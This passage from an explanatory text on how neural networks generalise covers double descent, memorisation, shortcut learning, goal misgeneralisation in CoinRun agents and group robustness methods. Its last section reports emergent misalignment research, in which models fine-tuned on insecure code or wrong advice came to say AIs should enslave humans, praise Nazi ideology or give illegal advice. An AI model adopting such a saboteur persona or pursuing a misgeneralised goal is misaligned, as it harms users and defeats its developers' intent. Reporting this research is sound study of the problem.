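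A small norm doesn't guarantee a good model. Zhang and colleagues computed a minimum-norm fit to the MNIST digits and got a test error of only 1.2% without any regularisation. Applying a wavelet transform to the images first halved the error to 0.6%, although the norm rose from about 220 to 390. Norms can be compared only between models that use the same features. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that the minimum-norm fit relies more on features with large values, because these need only small weights to have an effect. If the smooth, simple features are also the large ones, the fit will be smooth, much as it would be with Wilson's penalty.

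The size of the features also determines the order in which gradient descent learns them. In Lafon and Thomas's derivation, each step multiplies the remaining error along a direction by 1 − ησ², where η is the step size and σ² measures how much the training inputs vary along that direction. With η = 0.5, ten steps reduce the error to 0.1% of its initial value along a direction with σ² = 1, but only to 95% along one with σ² = 0.01. Gradient descent therefore learns strong patterns before the fine corrections that memorise individual examples. Lavie and colleagues note that extremely wide networks, whose weights barely move in training, behave almost exactly like this linear model. Most practical networks also change their features as they learn, and the theory for them is much less complete.

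Researchers disagree about how much of the bias comes from gradient descent. Vardi's survey describes the common view that gradient descent is a key factor, and shows that its effect depends on the architecture. In a linear classifier, training tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes, while in some layered linear networks it leads to solutions with few non-zero weights. Vardi reported in 2022 that the bias was not well understood for residual networks, a very common design. Wilson thinks the algorithm matters little. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fit its training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as ones trained by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method. He explains this by arguing that among the weight settings that fit real data, those that generalise vastly outnumber those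 that don't. On that account, most of the bias is already in the architecture, and gradient descent is a fast way to find a typical solution.

### Double descent

As a model grows, its test error often falls, rises and then falls again, which is called double descent. Textbooks used to draw only the first fall and the rise, a U-shaped curve on which the best size is between models with too few parameters to capture the pattern and models with so many that they fit the noise. The error peaks at the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit the training set perfectly, and falls again beyond it.

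Lavie and colleagues reproduce double descent by fitting polynomials to noisy samples of a smooth curve. Test error peaks when the number of parameters equals the number of samples. At that point, exactly one polynomial fits the samples perfectly, and it has to reproduce all the noise, even if that means swinging wildly between them. With more parameters, infinitely many polynomials fit perfectly, and gradient descent leads to the one with the smallest norm.

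A model that fits a wrong label exactly can make smaller errors on new inputs if it has more features. Suppose the right answer is always 0, but the only training example is wrongly labelled 1, and each feature varies independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the model has one feature, which is 0.1 in the training example, the only perfect fit has a weight of 10, and the typical error on new inputs is 10. If we add nine features that each equal 1 in the training example, the minimum-norm fit still reproduces the wrong label exactly. But it spreads the fit over ten weights with a norm of 0.33, so the typical error falls to 0.33.

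A larger family of models includes every perfect fit from a smaller one, so the smallest norm among its perfect fits can only stay the same or fall. Test error may not fall with it, because that still depends on whether small norms suit the problem. In Lavie and colleagues' experiment, the number of parameters had to be chosen carefully below the threshold, while any sufficiently large number worked well above it. They see this as a reason to make expensive models large, since nobody can afford to train a large language model several times to find the best size.

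Adding parameters is only one way to cross the threshold. Lafon and Thomas use a broader measure, effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Longer training and weaker regularisation increase it, and each can produce a second descent. The peak occurs where effective model complexity roughly equals the size of the training set, so adding examples also moves the threshold.

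### When fitting noise does little harm

Beyond the threshold, a model can fit wrong labels and still predict well. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe an influential account by Peter Bartlett and others, in which the learned function is the sum of a simple part and a spiky part. The simple part makes the predictions, and the spiky part shifts them at the training points to match every noisy label, with almost no effect elsewhere.

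A rough calculation for linear regression shows when this works. Suppose a few strong features carry the true pattern, and m weak features of equal variance are irrelevant to it. The labels of the n training examples contain noise of variance s², and m is much larger than n. The minimum-norm solution uses the weak features to fit the noise. On a new input, their many small contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving an additional squared error of about s² × n/m. With 1,000 examples, this is about 10% of the noise variance for 10,000 weak features and about 1% for 100,000.

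The weak features must not also absorb the true pattern. Together, they affect the strong features in the same way as an explicit penalty of size mε² on large weights. This penalty must be small compared with n times the variance of a strong feature, or the model will underestimate the pattern. Benign overfitting here therefore requires a great many irrelevant directions, each very weak. The exact theorems, which Lavie and colleagues summarise, state such conditions in terms of the covariance of the features.

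When the conditions for benign overfitting fail, the overfitting may be tempered or catastrophic. In the tempered case, the model is still roughly right, but fitting the noise has made it clearly worse. The peak of double descent is an example of the catastrophic case. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with only some of the labels randomised. The networks always fitted the training set perfectly, but their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. That looks more tempered than benign, although test error would have risen somewhat anyway because fewer correct labels remained.

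### Whether deep learning needed a new theory

Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2016 that nobody had yet found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple", and repeated this in a 2021 update. Wilson replies that PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds had provided such a measure decades earlier. He also denies that the phenomena are unique to deep learning. Physicists described double descent in 1989, and linear models show it too. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that long predates modern deep learning, reproduces the experiment with partly random labels.

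The 2021 update proposed a test for any measure of generalisation, which is that it must differ between true and random labels. The VC dimension fails because it depends only on the family of models. The compression bound passes. A random label from ten classes takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits to record, and random labels are almost never compressible. Anyone who has the images can read the labels off a network that has memorised them, so the file of a network trained on n images must contain at least 3.32n bits. The margin in the bound is then at least √(ln 10 / 2) = 1.07, or 107 percentage points, for a training set of any size. This makes the bound vacuous, which is the right result because the true error is 90%. A much shorter file can be enough for a network trained on the true labels, which is why Wilson's limit for CIFAR-10 is informative. He adds that such bounds also fall during the second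 descent, where larger networks fit the data equally well but compress better.

Sterkenburg and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete. In classical theory, a small family of models provably has a small generalisation gap, whether or not the world is simple. In the newer accounts, an individual model generalises because it is simple, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that shows this. They doubt that one is possible, because a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and a change of encoding can make a short description long. Counting parameters does not help either, since the family of functions sin(αx) has only one parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension. They concede that compression bounds apply to individual models, but these bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an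 assumption about the problem.

Wilson and his critics are each partly right. The compression bound works because there are few short files. Its proof doesn't require the functions to be simple in the everyday sense, so a short list of very complicated functions, fixed in advance, would have the same guarantee. The bound is informative because networks are observed to fit real data with functions that ordinary encodings can compress. Wilson can measure this compressibility and turn it into a guarantee, so his critics give him too little credit when they say he uses the word "simplicity" in place of a theorem. But he has not proved that networks will fit real data this way, and he calls it an open question why larger networks compress better.

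A full explanation must cover the data as well as the networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the claim that the world itself is simple too sweeping to explain much, and suggest that people also help to make data simple by how they collect and sort them. The nursery's white board and fixed lamp, for example, remove most of the variation that a classifier would otherwise have to handle. This explanation applies only to data collected under such conditions, so it gives no reason to expect the same simplicity in photographs that growers take outdoors.

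Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood. He considers benign overfitting much less distinctive of deep learning than the ability of networks to learn their own features, or of large language models to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt. Zhao argues more broadly that no single classical framework explains the success of deep learning, and that each theory covers a real mechanism under its own assumptions. The evidence fits Zhao's view better than either of the simpler claims, that generalisation needed rethinking or that it never did.

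### Equal test scores, different models

The theories above explain why training tends to find a function with low risk on P, but there may be many such functions, and they can disagree on inputs not drawn from P. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

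The two-weight model shows how this happens. Suppose the disease always causes both brown spots and yellowing on the nursery's leaves. The features x₁ (spots) and x₂ (yellowing) are both 1 on a diseased leaf and both 0 on a healthy one. The model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and classifies the leaf as diseased if the result is above 0.5. Any weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so the difference between them stays the same. If the random starting weights are (0.3, −0.1), training ends at (0.7, 0.3), and if they are (−0.4, 0.2), it ends at (0.2, 0.8).

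Both models classify every leaf from P correctly, so no test set from the nursery, however large, can reveal a difference between them. In an orchard, some healthy leaves turn yellow because they lack nitrogen. These leaves have x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The first model outputs 0.3 and correctly classifies them as healthy, while the second outputs 0.8 and classifies them as diseased. The models differ only because they were trained with different random seeds, the numbers that set their starting weights.

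D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in large practical systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, confirmed that their scores on ordinary held-out data were about equal, and then gave them stress tests. These tests compared subgroups of the data, used inputs from a changed distribution, or altered single inputs to see whether the answer changed. In every application, models with nearly equal test scores differed on the stress tests. Many different neural networks can fit the same training data about equally well. Wilson describes experiments in which paths of almost constant training loss connected separately trained networks, and the networks along a path made different predictions on test inputs.

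The spread between seeds distinguishes underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which every seed relies on the same shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks reflected judgements that may have used information missing from the image, so the most accurate model on the training distribution had to use them. Removing this kind of shortcut lowers the test score. In the yellow-leaf example, a model can be accurate without using yellowing, since the weights (1, 0), which ignore it, are also perfect on P. The nursery could train several models, test them on a few dozen healthy leaves that lack nitrogen, and keep one that passes without losing accuracy on its own photographs.

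## How the size and make-up of the training data decide what is learned

To deal with its yellow but healthy leaves, the nursery could also add photographs of some of them to the training set. A few dozen pictures would hardly change the size of the set, but they would change which weights fit it. The size and make-up of a training set have separate effects on what a model learns, and the effect of size is simpler.

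### What more examples buy

A learning curve shows how test error falls as the training set grows. For many models it roughly follows a power law,

error(n) ≈ c + a × n^(−b)

where n is the number of training examples, c is the error that no amount of data removes, and a and b describe how the rest shrinks. In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiment with handwritten digits, b was about 0.43. At that rate, doubling the training set removes about a quarter of the error, and halving the error takes five times as many examples. If the nursery's classifier followed the same curve with c = 0, its 4% error with 2,400 training photographs would fall to 1.5% with 24,000 and 0.6% with 240,000.

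Developers of large language models rely on similar curves, called scaling laws, which relate performance to model size and the amounts of data and computation. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Shadows*, point out that researchers know much less about how the kind of data affects these curves. Zhao adds that a scaling law may summarise what happens without fully explaining what causes it.

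A long tail of rare types could produce a power law. Suppose inputs fall into a great many types, the i-th most common type makes up a share of inputs proportional to 1/i², and a model handles a type correctly once it has seen one example of it. After n examples, the unseen types are mostly those with a share below 1/n, and their combined share is proportional to 1/√n. That combined share is about 2.2% after 1,000 examples and 1.1% after 4,000. Further gains come from increasingly rare types, so progress slows but doesn't stop.

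A learning curve shows only the average error on P. If the nursery collected ten times as many photographs on its white board, and the shift to orchards still added 9 points, the growers' error rate would fall only from 13% to 10.5%. The curve also doesn't show which inputs the model still gets wrong, or which features it uses to get the others right.

### Estimating what the sample has missed

A sample gives some evidence of how often types missing from it will appear. Suppose a company sorts 1,000 customer requests to its chatbot by type and finds that 120 of them are the only request of their type. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is that about 120/1,000, or 12%, of future requests will be of types not in the sample.

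We can see why by taking each request out of the sample in turn and checking whether its type occurs among the other 999. For exactly 120 requests, it doesn't. Each check is like the arrival of a new request after 999 earlier ones, so about 12% of new requests should have an unfamiliar type.

The same reasoning shows how much single examples matter. If 30 types occur exactly twice, they account for 60 requests, and removing any one of these leaves a single request of its type in the sample. About 6% of future requests will therefore belong to a type that appears exactly once in the sample. A chatbot that learned nothing from single examples would be unprepared for these requests as well as for the 12%.

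The estimate needs no assumption about how many types exist or how common they are. However, it depends on how finely people sort the requests, and it doesn't show what the missing types are or how much harm a mistake on them would do. It also assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the sample, in which case data coverage is about 88%. A type that is common in use but never occurs under P, such as a leaf at dusk in the nursery's case, has no effect on the estimate.

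### Why rare types may have to be memorised

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, asked what a learner should do with types that it has seen only once. He defined the memorisation of the label of example i as

mem(i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S without example i]

If a network classifies a photograph correctly in 98% of the training runs that include it and in 10% of those that leave it out, the photograph's memorisation score is the difference, 0.88. The average score over the training examples equals the generalisation gap in expectation. The nursery's gap of 3 percentage points corresponds to about 72 fully memorised labels among its 2,400 training photographs.

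Suppose one of those photographs shows a healthy leaf of an unusual variety with red patches, and nothing in the other pictures helps to classify it. If the variety makes up about one leaf in 2,400, memorising the label improves the predictions for all later leaves of that variety. If the leaf is a freak that turns up once in ten million, memorising the label achieves nothing. There is no way to tell from a single photograph how common such leaves are. But memorising a freak does almost no harm, because such leaves hardly ever occur, so the best policy is to memorise the label in either case.

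Feldman turned this argument into a bound:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples that the model gets wrong)

A "single example" is one whose type occurs once in the training set. If α is the share of inputs that belong to a type, then

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

This is the average share of a type that occurred exactly once among n examples. In the chatbot's sample, the Good–Turing estimate gives 6%/120 = 0.05% per type, or 0.5/n.

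Feldman calculates the loss of accuracy for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common type has a share proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 types and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n and about 17% of the examples are the only ones of their type. A learner that fails to fit these examples and has to guess among ten classes loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy (17% × 0.47 × 0.9). Even the best learner has an error rate of about 15%. This agrees with the Good–Turing estimate that 17% of new inputs are of unseen types, since nine out of ten guesses about them are wrong.

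The argument shows that fitting every example can be necessary for good predictions on data with a long tail, whereas the theory of benign overfitting shows only that it can be tolerable. The learner should fit even a wrong label on a single example, as long as the recorded label is the most likely one. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, states that mislabelled examples cannot be statistically distinguished from useful examples of rare types during training. When a mislabelled example belongs to a common type, the other examples reveal the right answer, and memorising the mistake can do harm.

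Some evidence that memorisation improves accuracy comes from differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one example and so prevents a model from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites a comparison in which the same models scored 98% with privacy and 99.2% without it on MNIST digits, and 82.7% with it and 92.8% without it on photographs of house numbers. But private training also adds noise, so the lack of memorisation may not explain the whole difference.

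The theory assumes that the rest of the data do not reveal a rare type's label, and that memorising one example also changes the predictions for others of its type. Feldman proves the second assumption for some linear classifiers and considers it likely for deep networks. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, notes that it is unclear how far such results apply to typical data sets, and that memorisation can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of their features.

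### How a shortcut survives more data

A model makes errors on rare types of input because it has too little evidence about them, whereas a shortcut causes errors because the training data contain plenty of evidence for the wrong feature.

Suppose the nursery takes a new set of photographs and puts most diseased leaves on a grey bench and most healthy ones on the white board. The background then agrees with the label in 95% of the pictures. Brown spots are a perfect sign of the disease, but they are small, and the model detects their presence or absence correctly in only 90% of the pictures, whatever the background. Half of the leaves are diseased. The best way to combine two independent clues like these is to add their log-odds:

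score = ± ln(95/5) ± ln(90/10) = ± 2.94 ± 2.20

Each sign is plus if the clue points to disease and minus if it points to health. When the clues disagree, the background outweighs the spots, so the model always gives the answer that the background points to. It is right on 95% of photographs from P and wrong on every counterexample (a diseased leaf on the white board or a healthy one on the bench).

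A set of 1,000 photographs contains about 950 ordinary pictures and 50 counterexamples, and a set of 100,000 contains about 95,000 and 5,000. The ratio is 19 to 1 in both, so the weight of the background stays at 2.94. More data of the same mix would help only if the model learned from it to detect spots with more than 95% accuracy.

Suppose the staff add 56 counterexamples to the first 1,000 photographs, half diseased and half healthy. The ratio becomes 950 to 106, and the weight of the background falls to ln(950/106) = 2.19, slightly less than the weight of the spots. The model now follows the spots and is right 90% of the time on either background. Its accuracy on the original mix falls from 95% to 90%, just as removing the ink-mark shortcut lowered the test score on the skin-cancer images.

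Real networks differ from this calculation in two ways. They tend to learn simple features before complicated ones, so they may rely on an easy feature even where a harder one would work better. They can also memorise individual examples, so a network can use the background to classify the 950 ordinary pictures and memorise the other 50. The training error is then zero, and nothing pushes the network to learn about spots.

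Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested the effect of counterexamples with images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half, which determined the label, showed something harder to classify, such as a car or a truck. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on the digit alone and got 0% right in the worst-performing group of mismatched test images. When the digit matched the label in 99% of training images, the networks also learned the harder feature well.

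### Waterbirds

The best-known experiment on shortcuts uses a data set that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, lakes and the sea. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background:

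| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The researchers took a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, already trained on ImageNet, and trained it further until it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was only 60.0%. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on average and 0% on the two rare groups, so a high average is weak evidence that a network has learned about birds.

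The network learned to classify by background first. After one pass through the data, it relied on almost nothing else, and its accuracy was already 93.8% on average but only 6.7% in the worst group. Full training raised worst-group accuracy to 60.0%. Since training accuracy was 100% in every group, the remaining errors in the worst group were entirely a generalisation gap. The network had fitted the 56 waterbirds on land partly by memorising them.

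Kirichenko and colleagues varied the share of training images in which the background matched the bird. When all the backgrounds matched, accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%. It rose to 73.8% with 5% counterexamples and to 91.9% with backgrounds split evenly, so the first 5% of counterexamples produced about two thirds of the total gain. Their 73.8% is higher than the 60.0% given above for the same mix because they trained the network differently.

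### Hospital tokens in X-rays

The failure seen in the artificial Waterbirds dataset also occurs in data collected for medical use. In 2018, Zech and colleagues studied networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals. Kirichenko and colleagues cite the study as an especially alarming case because the networks relied on metal tokens that identified the hospital instead of on signs of pneumonia. These tokens help a classifier when pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at another.

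Suppose, as an invented example, that two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and that 30% of the images from one and 1% of those from the other show pneumonia. A network that reads only the token identifying the hospital gives every image from the first hospital a higher score. Given one image with pneumonia and one without, it scores the one with pneumonia higher 78% of the time, counting a tie as half. Within either hospital it does no better than chance, and at a third hospital the token is useless. More X-rays from the same two hospitals would still give a figure of about 78%, so they would not reveal this failure.

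### A coin that is always on the right

Reinforcement-learning agents can also learn shortcuts. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so developers can train an agent on as many different ones as they want. The agent receives a reward only for collecting the coin.

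In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it was in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, going right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what it was rewarded for.

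Training on many levels did not prevent this. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. That figure overstates what the agent had learned about coins, since an agent that runs to the right will often hit one by accident. The agent beat the baseline by only 3.63 points, and may have done so because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

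Moving the coin in a few training levels had a much larger effect. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed at random in different shares of the levels. When the share was just 2%, the agents missed the coin far less often in the test, and larger shares reduced the failures further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that the coin's positions don't have to cover the whole level either. An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level also found coins everywhere else.

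It is hard to predict how many counterexamples will be enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the agents learned to go to that corner. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line was tested with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in the training data made colour a better guide than shape, so the preference for colour came from the inductive bias of the network and its training.

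### Variety as distinct from quantity

These experiments changed the mix in one known respect. Other researchers have asked whether variety in general improves generalisation when the amount of data stays the same.

Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of examples from linear-regression problems, and varied the number of different problems. When there were too few, the network treated a new problem as if it had to resemble one it had trained on. Above a threshold, it solved new problems about as well as ridge regression, a standard statistical method, even though it had trained on only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

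CLIP, an image model that OpenAI trained on pictures and captions from the web, lost much less accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images than earlier classifiers did. Fang and colleagues (2022) tested separately whether this was due to the size of its training set, the use of captions or the training method, and concluded that the main cause was the diversity of the training images.

Zou and colleagues compared two ways of narrowing a language model's training data. They trained several versions of a model with 0.6 billion parameters on about 1.2 trillion tokens. For the first half of training, one version used a random tenth of that half's data, repeated ten times. Another used all the texts for that half, but a second language model first rewrote them with more common words and more standard forms, for example by translating programs in different languages into a single programming language.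 Every version used the full, varied data for the second half.

Zou and colleagues then examined the weights, mainly by measuring the share of weight matrices whose spectrum has a tail exponent in a range that researchers associate with good training. The final share was 78.6% for the model with varied data throughout, 81.3% for the one with repeated data and 77.2% for the one with rewritten data. They conclude that a model recovers from repetition but not fully from a loss of variety.

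This is weak evidence. A gap of 1.4 points is small, given that changing only the schedule of step sizes lowered the share to 61.2%, and the measure does not test what the models can do. In another of their experiments, removing repeated prompts from the training data of a model for images and text lowered the share from 61.6% to 58.9%, even though the model's scores improved in four out of five categories of benchmarks.

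Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) measured behaviour directly in *LECAT*. They added invented facts, such as that "pezzdens" are fast, to a collection of children's stories and trained a small model with 68 million parameters on them. Some versions of the collection always stated the fact plainly. Others conveyed it only through individual examples, through exceptions, or with circumstances that made it more or less true, and one version mixed all of these. A model that has learned the fact flexibly should give "fast" a higher probability for a pezzden with a helpful feature than for pezzdens in general, a hardly lower probability for one with an irrelevant feature, and a lower probability for one with a handicap.

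The mixture got 51% of these comparisons right, plain repetition 47%, individual examples 45% and exceptions alone about 41%. Each kind of text taught a different part of the skill, which these totals don't show. After plain repetition, the model kept the association under irrelevant changes in 90% of comparisons, but a helpful feature strengthened it in only 3%. After texts that described circumstances, the model kept the association under irrelevant changes in 35%, and a helpful feature strengthened it in 62%.

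Even the mixture scored only at about chance overall, because every version failed almost completely at one comparison, between a weakened fact and a contradicted one. In larger models trained on ordinary text, Mun and colleagues found only weak correlations between the kinds of statement in the data and this flexibility. The case that variety matters is therefore strong for images and for small, controlled problems, but these two studies only make it plausible for language models of practical size.

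### Remedies that change the mix

If the developers know which shortcut to expect, the most direct remedy is to collect counterexamples. The nursery can photograph diseased leaves on the white board and healthy ones on the bench. Each picture adds new information because it shows the reliable feature in a situation where the shortcut fails. However, collecting counterexamples may be expensive or impossible for rare diseases or past medical records.

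Reweighting makes the counterexamples already in a data set count for more. In the leaf example, counting each of the 50 counterexamples 19 times would balance the 950 ordinary pictures and reduce the weight the model gives the background to zero. But there would still be only 50 different counterexamples, and once a network has memorised them, its loss on them is zero, so multiplying that loss by 19 has no effect.

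Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. With training examples divided into groups S₁, …, S_m, it looks for the model f that minimises

max over g of R̂(f, S_g)

Sagawa and colleagues do this by giving each group a weight. At each step, the algorithm increases each group's weight in proportion to the exponential of its loss, rescales the weights to add up to 1, and updates the network with the weighted loss. A group with many errors thus gains influence until the network does better on it.

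Used on its own, the method has the same weakness as reweighting, because once a network fits every training image, the worst group's loss is close to zero. The plain version raised the worst group's accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds but did not help on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Making the penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger, so that the network could no longer fit everything, raised accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group to 84.6%. Adding a term C/√n_g to the loss, where n_g is the size of group g, raised it further to 90.5%. This term gives priority to small groups because they have larger generalisation gaps.

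This qualifies the finding of Zhang and colleagues that networks generalise without regularisation. Their result concerned average accuracy. For rare groups, regularisation can matter a great deal, but only when combined with a suitable training objective. Under the same strong penalty, ordinary training's accuracy on the worst group fell to 21.3%, because a network that can't fit everything minimises its average loss by fitting the common cases rather than the rare ones.

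Sagawa and colleagues also compared the methods after tuning each of them separately. In CelebA the task was to recognise blond hair, and the rarest group was blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 images. In MultiNLI the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" were a shortcut to "contradicts". The table gives test accuracy in per cent:

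| Training method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.0 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Reweighted groups | 95.1 | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 27.7 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.5. Average accuracy fell because the background does help on P, as in the leaf example. The trade is worth making if waterbirds on land are more common in deployment than in the training set, or if errors on them are especially serious.

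Much of the gain may not require a special algorithm. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that balancing classes or groups, by reweighting examples or discarding some, did as well as the best specialised methods. Cutting all four Waterbirds groups to the size of the smallest, which has 56 images, would leave 224 of the 4,795 images. Competitive results from such drastic methods suggest that the proportions of the data matter more here than the quantity.

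Another remedy is to keep the network's internal features and retrain only the last layer, which combines them into an answer, on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues tested their Waterbirds networks on birds against a plain grey background. All of them, including the one trained without counterexamples, reached about 94% accuracy in the worst group, almost as high as a network trained on grey backgrounds. The networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight in the final decision. In the leaf example, retraining the last layer would change the weights from 2.94 and 2.20 to 0 and 2.20.

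Kirichenko and colleagues report that retraining the last layer matches or exceeds the best earlier methods on standard tests, and takes only minutes even for large ImageNet networks. Retraining works better with new images than with ones the network has already fitted. It also works only if the reliable feature is still available in the last layer. They could not recover that feature well when the two halves of the images always agreed and the harder half showed cars and trucks. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer. They retrained the classifier on features from all layers instead and got significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

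### Knowing which groups to balance

All of these remedies require someone to know, at least roughly, what the shortcut is. Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) stresses that the retraining stage needs a small data set that the shortcut does not affect, and someone has to recognise such a set.

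Group DRO can help even when the group labels are inexact. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the labels for men and women with a related label, whether the person wore lipstick, and four irrelevant ones, such as whether the person wore glasses. This produced 64 groups instead of four. Group DRO still achieved 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the right labels and 37.8% for ordinary training.

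Other methods try to find the groups automatically. They train a first network, treat the examples it does badly on as the likely counterexamples, and give these more weight when training a second network. But Kirichenko and colleagues point out that even these methods are tuned on a validation set with many examples from the rare groups. Idrissi and colleagues also found that group labels matter more for choosing between models than for training them. Sagawa and colleagues could build a balanced validation set for Waterbirds because they had placed the backgrounds themselves, and they expect tuning to be harder and noisier without one. If the nursery staff have not noticed that most diseased leaves lie on the grey bench, their validation set will have the same 95% agreement as their training set, and choosing the most accurate model on it will favour one that relies on the bench.

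## How a few fine-tuning examples change a language model's wider behaviour

Suppose the nursery also wants a chatbot for apple growers. The staff fine-tune an existing language model, continuing its training on a small set of their own examples, say 300 questions about leaf diseases with good answers. This changes the model's weights, which also produce its answers about tax, medicine or anything else a grower may ask. None of the 300 examples covers those subjects, so how fine-tuning affects those answers depends largely on what the model learned in pretraining.

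Pretraining on text from millions of writers lets a model continue a text in many different characters. Fine-tuning can work largely by making one of these characters more likely, which takes far less evidence than building a new behaviour. As a rough illustration, suppose the pretrained model is a mixture of 99.9% careful programmer and 0.1% saboteur. The careful programmer's code contains a security hole 20% of the time, and the saboteur's does 80% of the time. Each training example with a hole then multiplies the odds of the saboteur by 80/20 = 4. The odds start at 1 to 999, are about even after five examples and reach about 1,000 to 1 after ten. The saboteur's habits outside programming become more likely too.

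The calculation shows how pretraining can act as a prior for fine-tuning, although gradient descent does not compute these odds and the experiments below used far more than ten examples. Much of a fine-tuned model's inductive bias comes from pretraining, whereas a network that starts from random weights gets its bias from the architecture and the training algorithm.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that contained a security vulnerability, without any comment or warning. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests.

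Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another language model to rate the answers for harm. On a selected set of questions, 20% of the answers were misaligned. Some claimed that AIs should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology or gave illegal advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% in the later GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models.

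Control experiments by Betley and colleagues narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so training on code is not enough. Neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests, whereas the insecure-code models typically still refused such requests. The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. These models did not become broadly misaligned either, so the code alone cannot be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the intent the examples imply. In the mixture calculation, a careful programmer who has been asked for a vulnerable example is as likely as a saboteur to write one, so each example leaves the odds unchanged.

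Other kinds of bad data also cause emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by fine-tuning models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. The effect also appeared in models without safety training, and when reinforcement learning rewarded bad answers.

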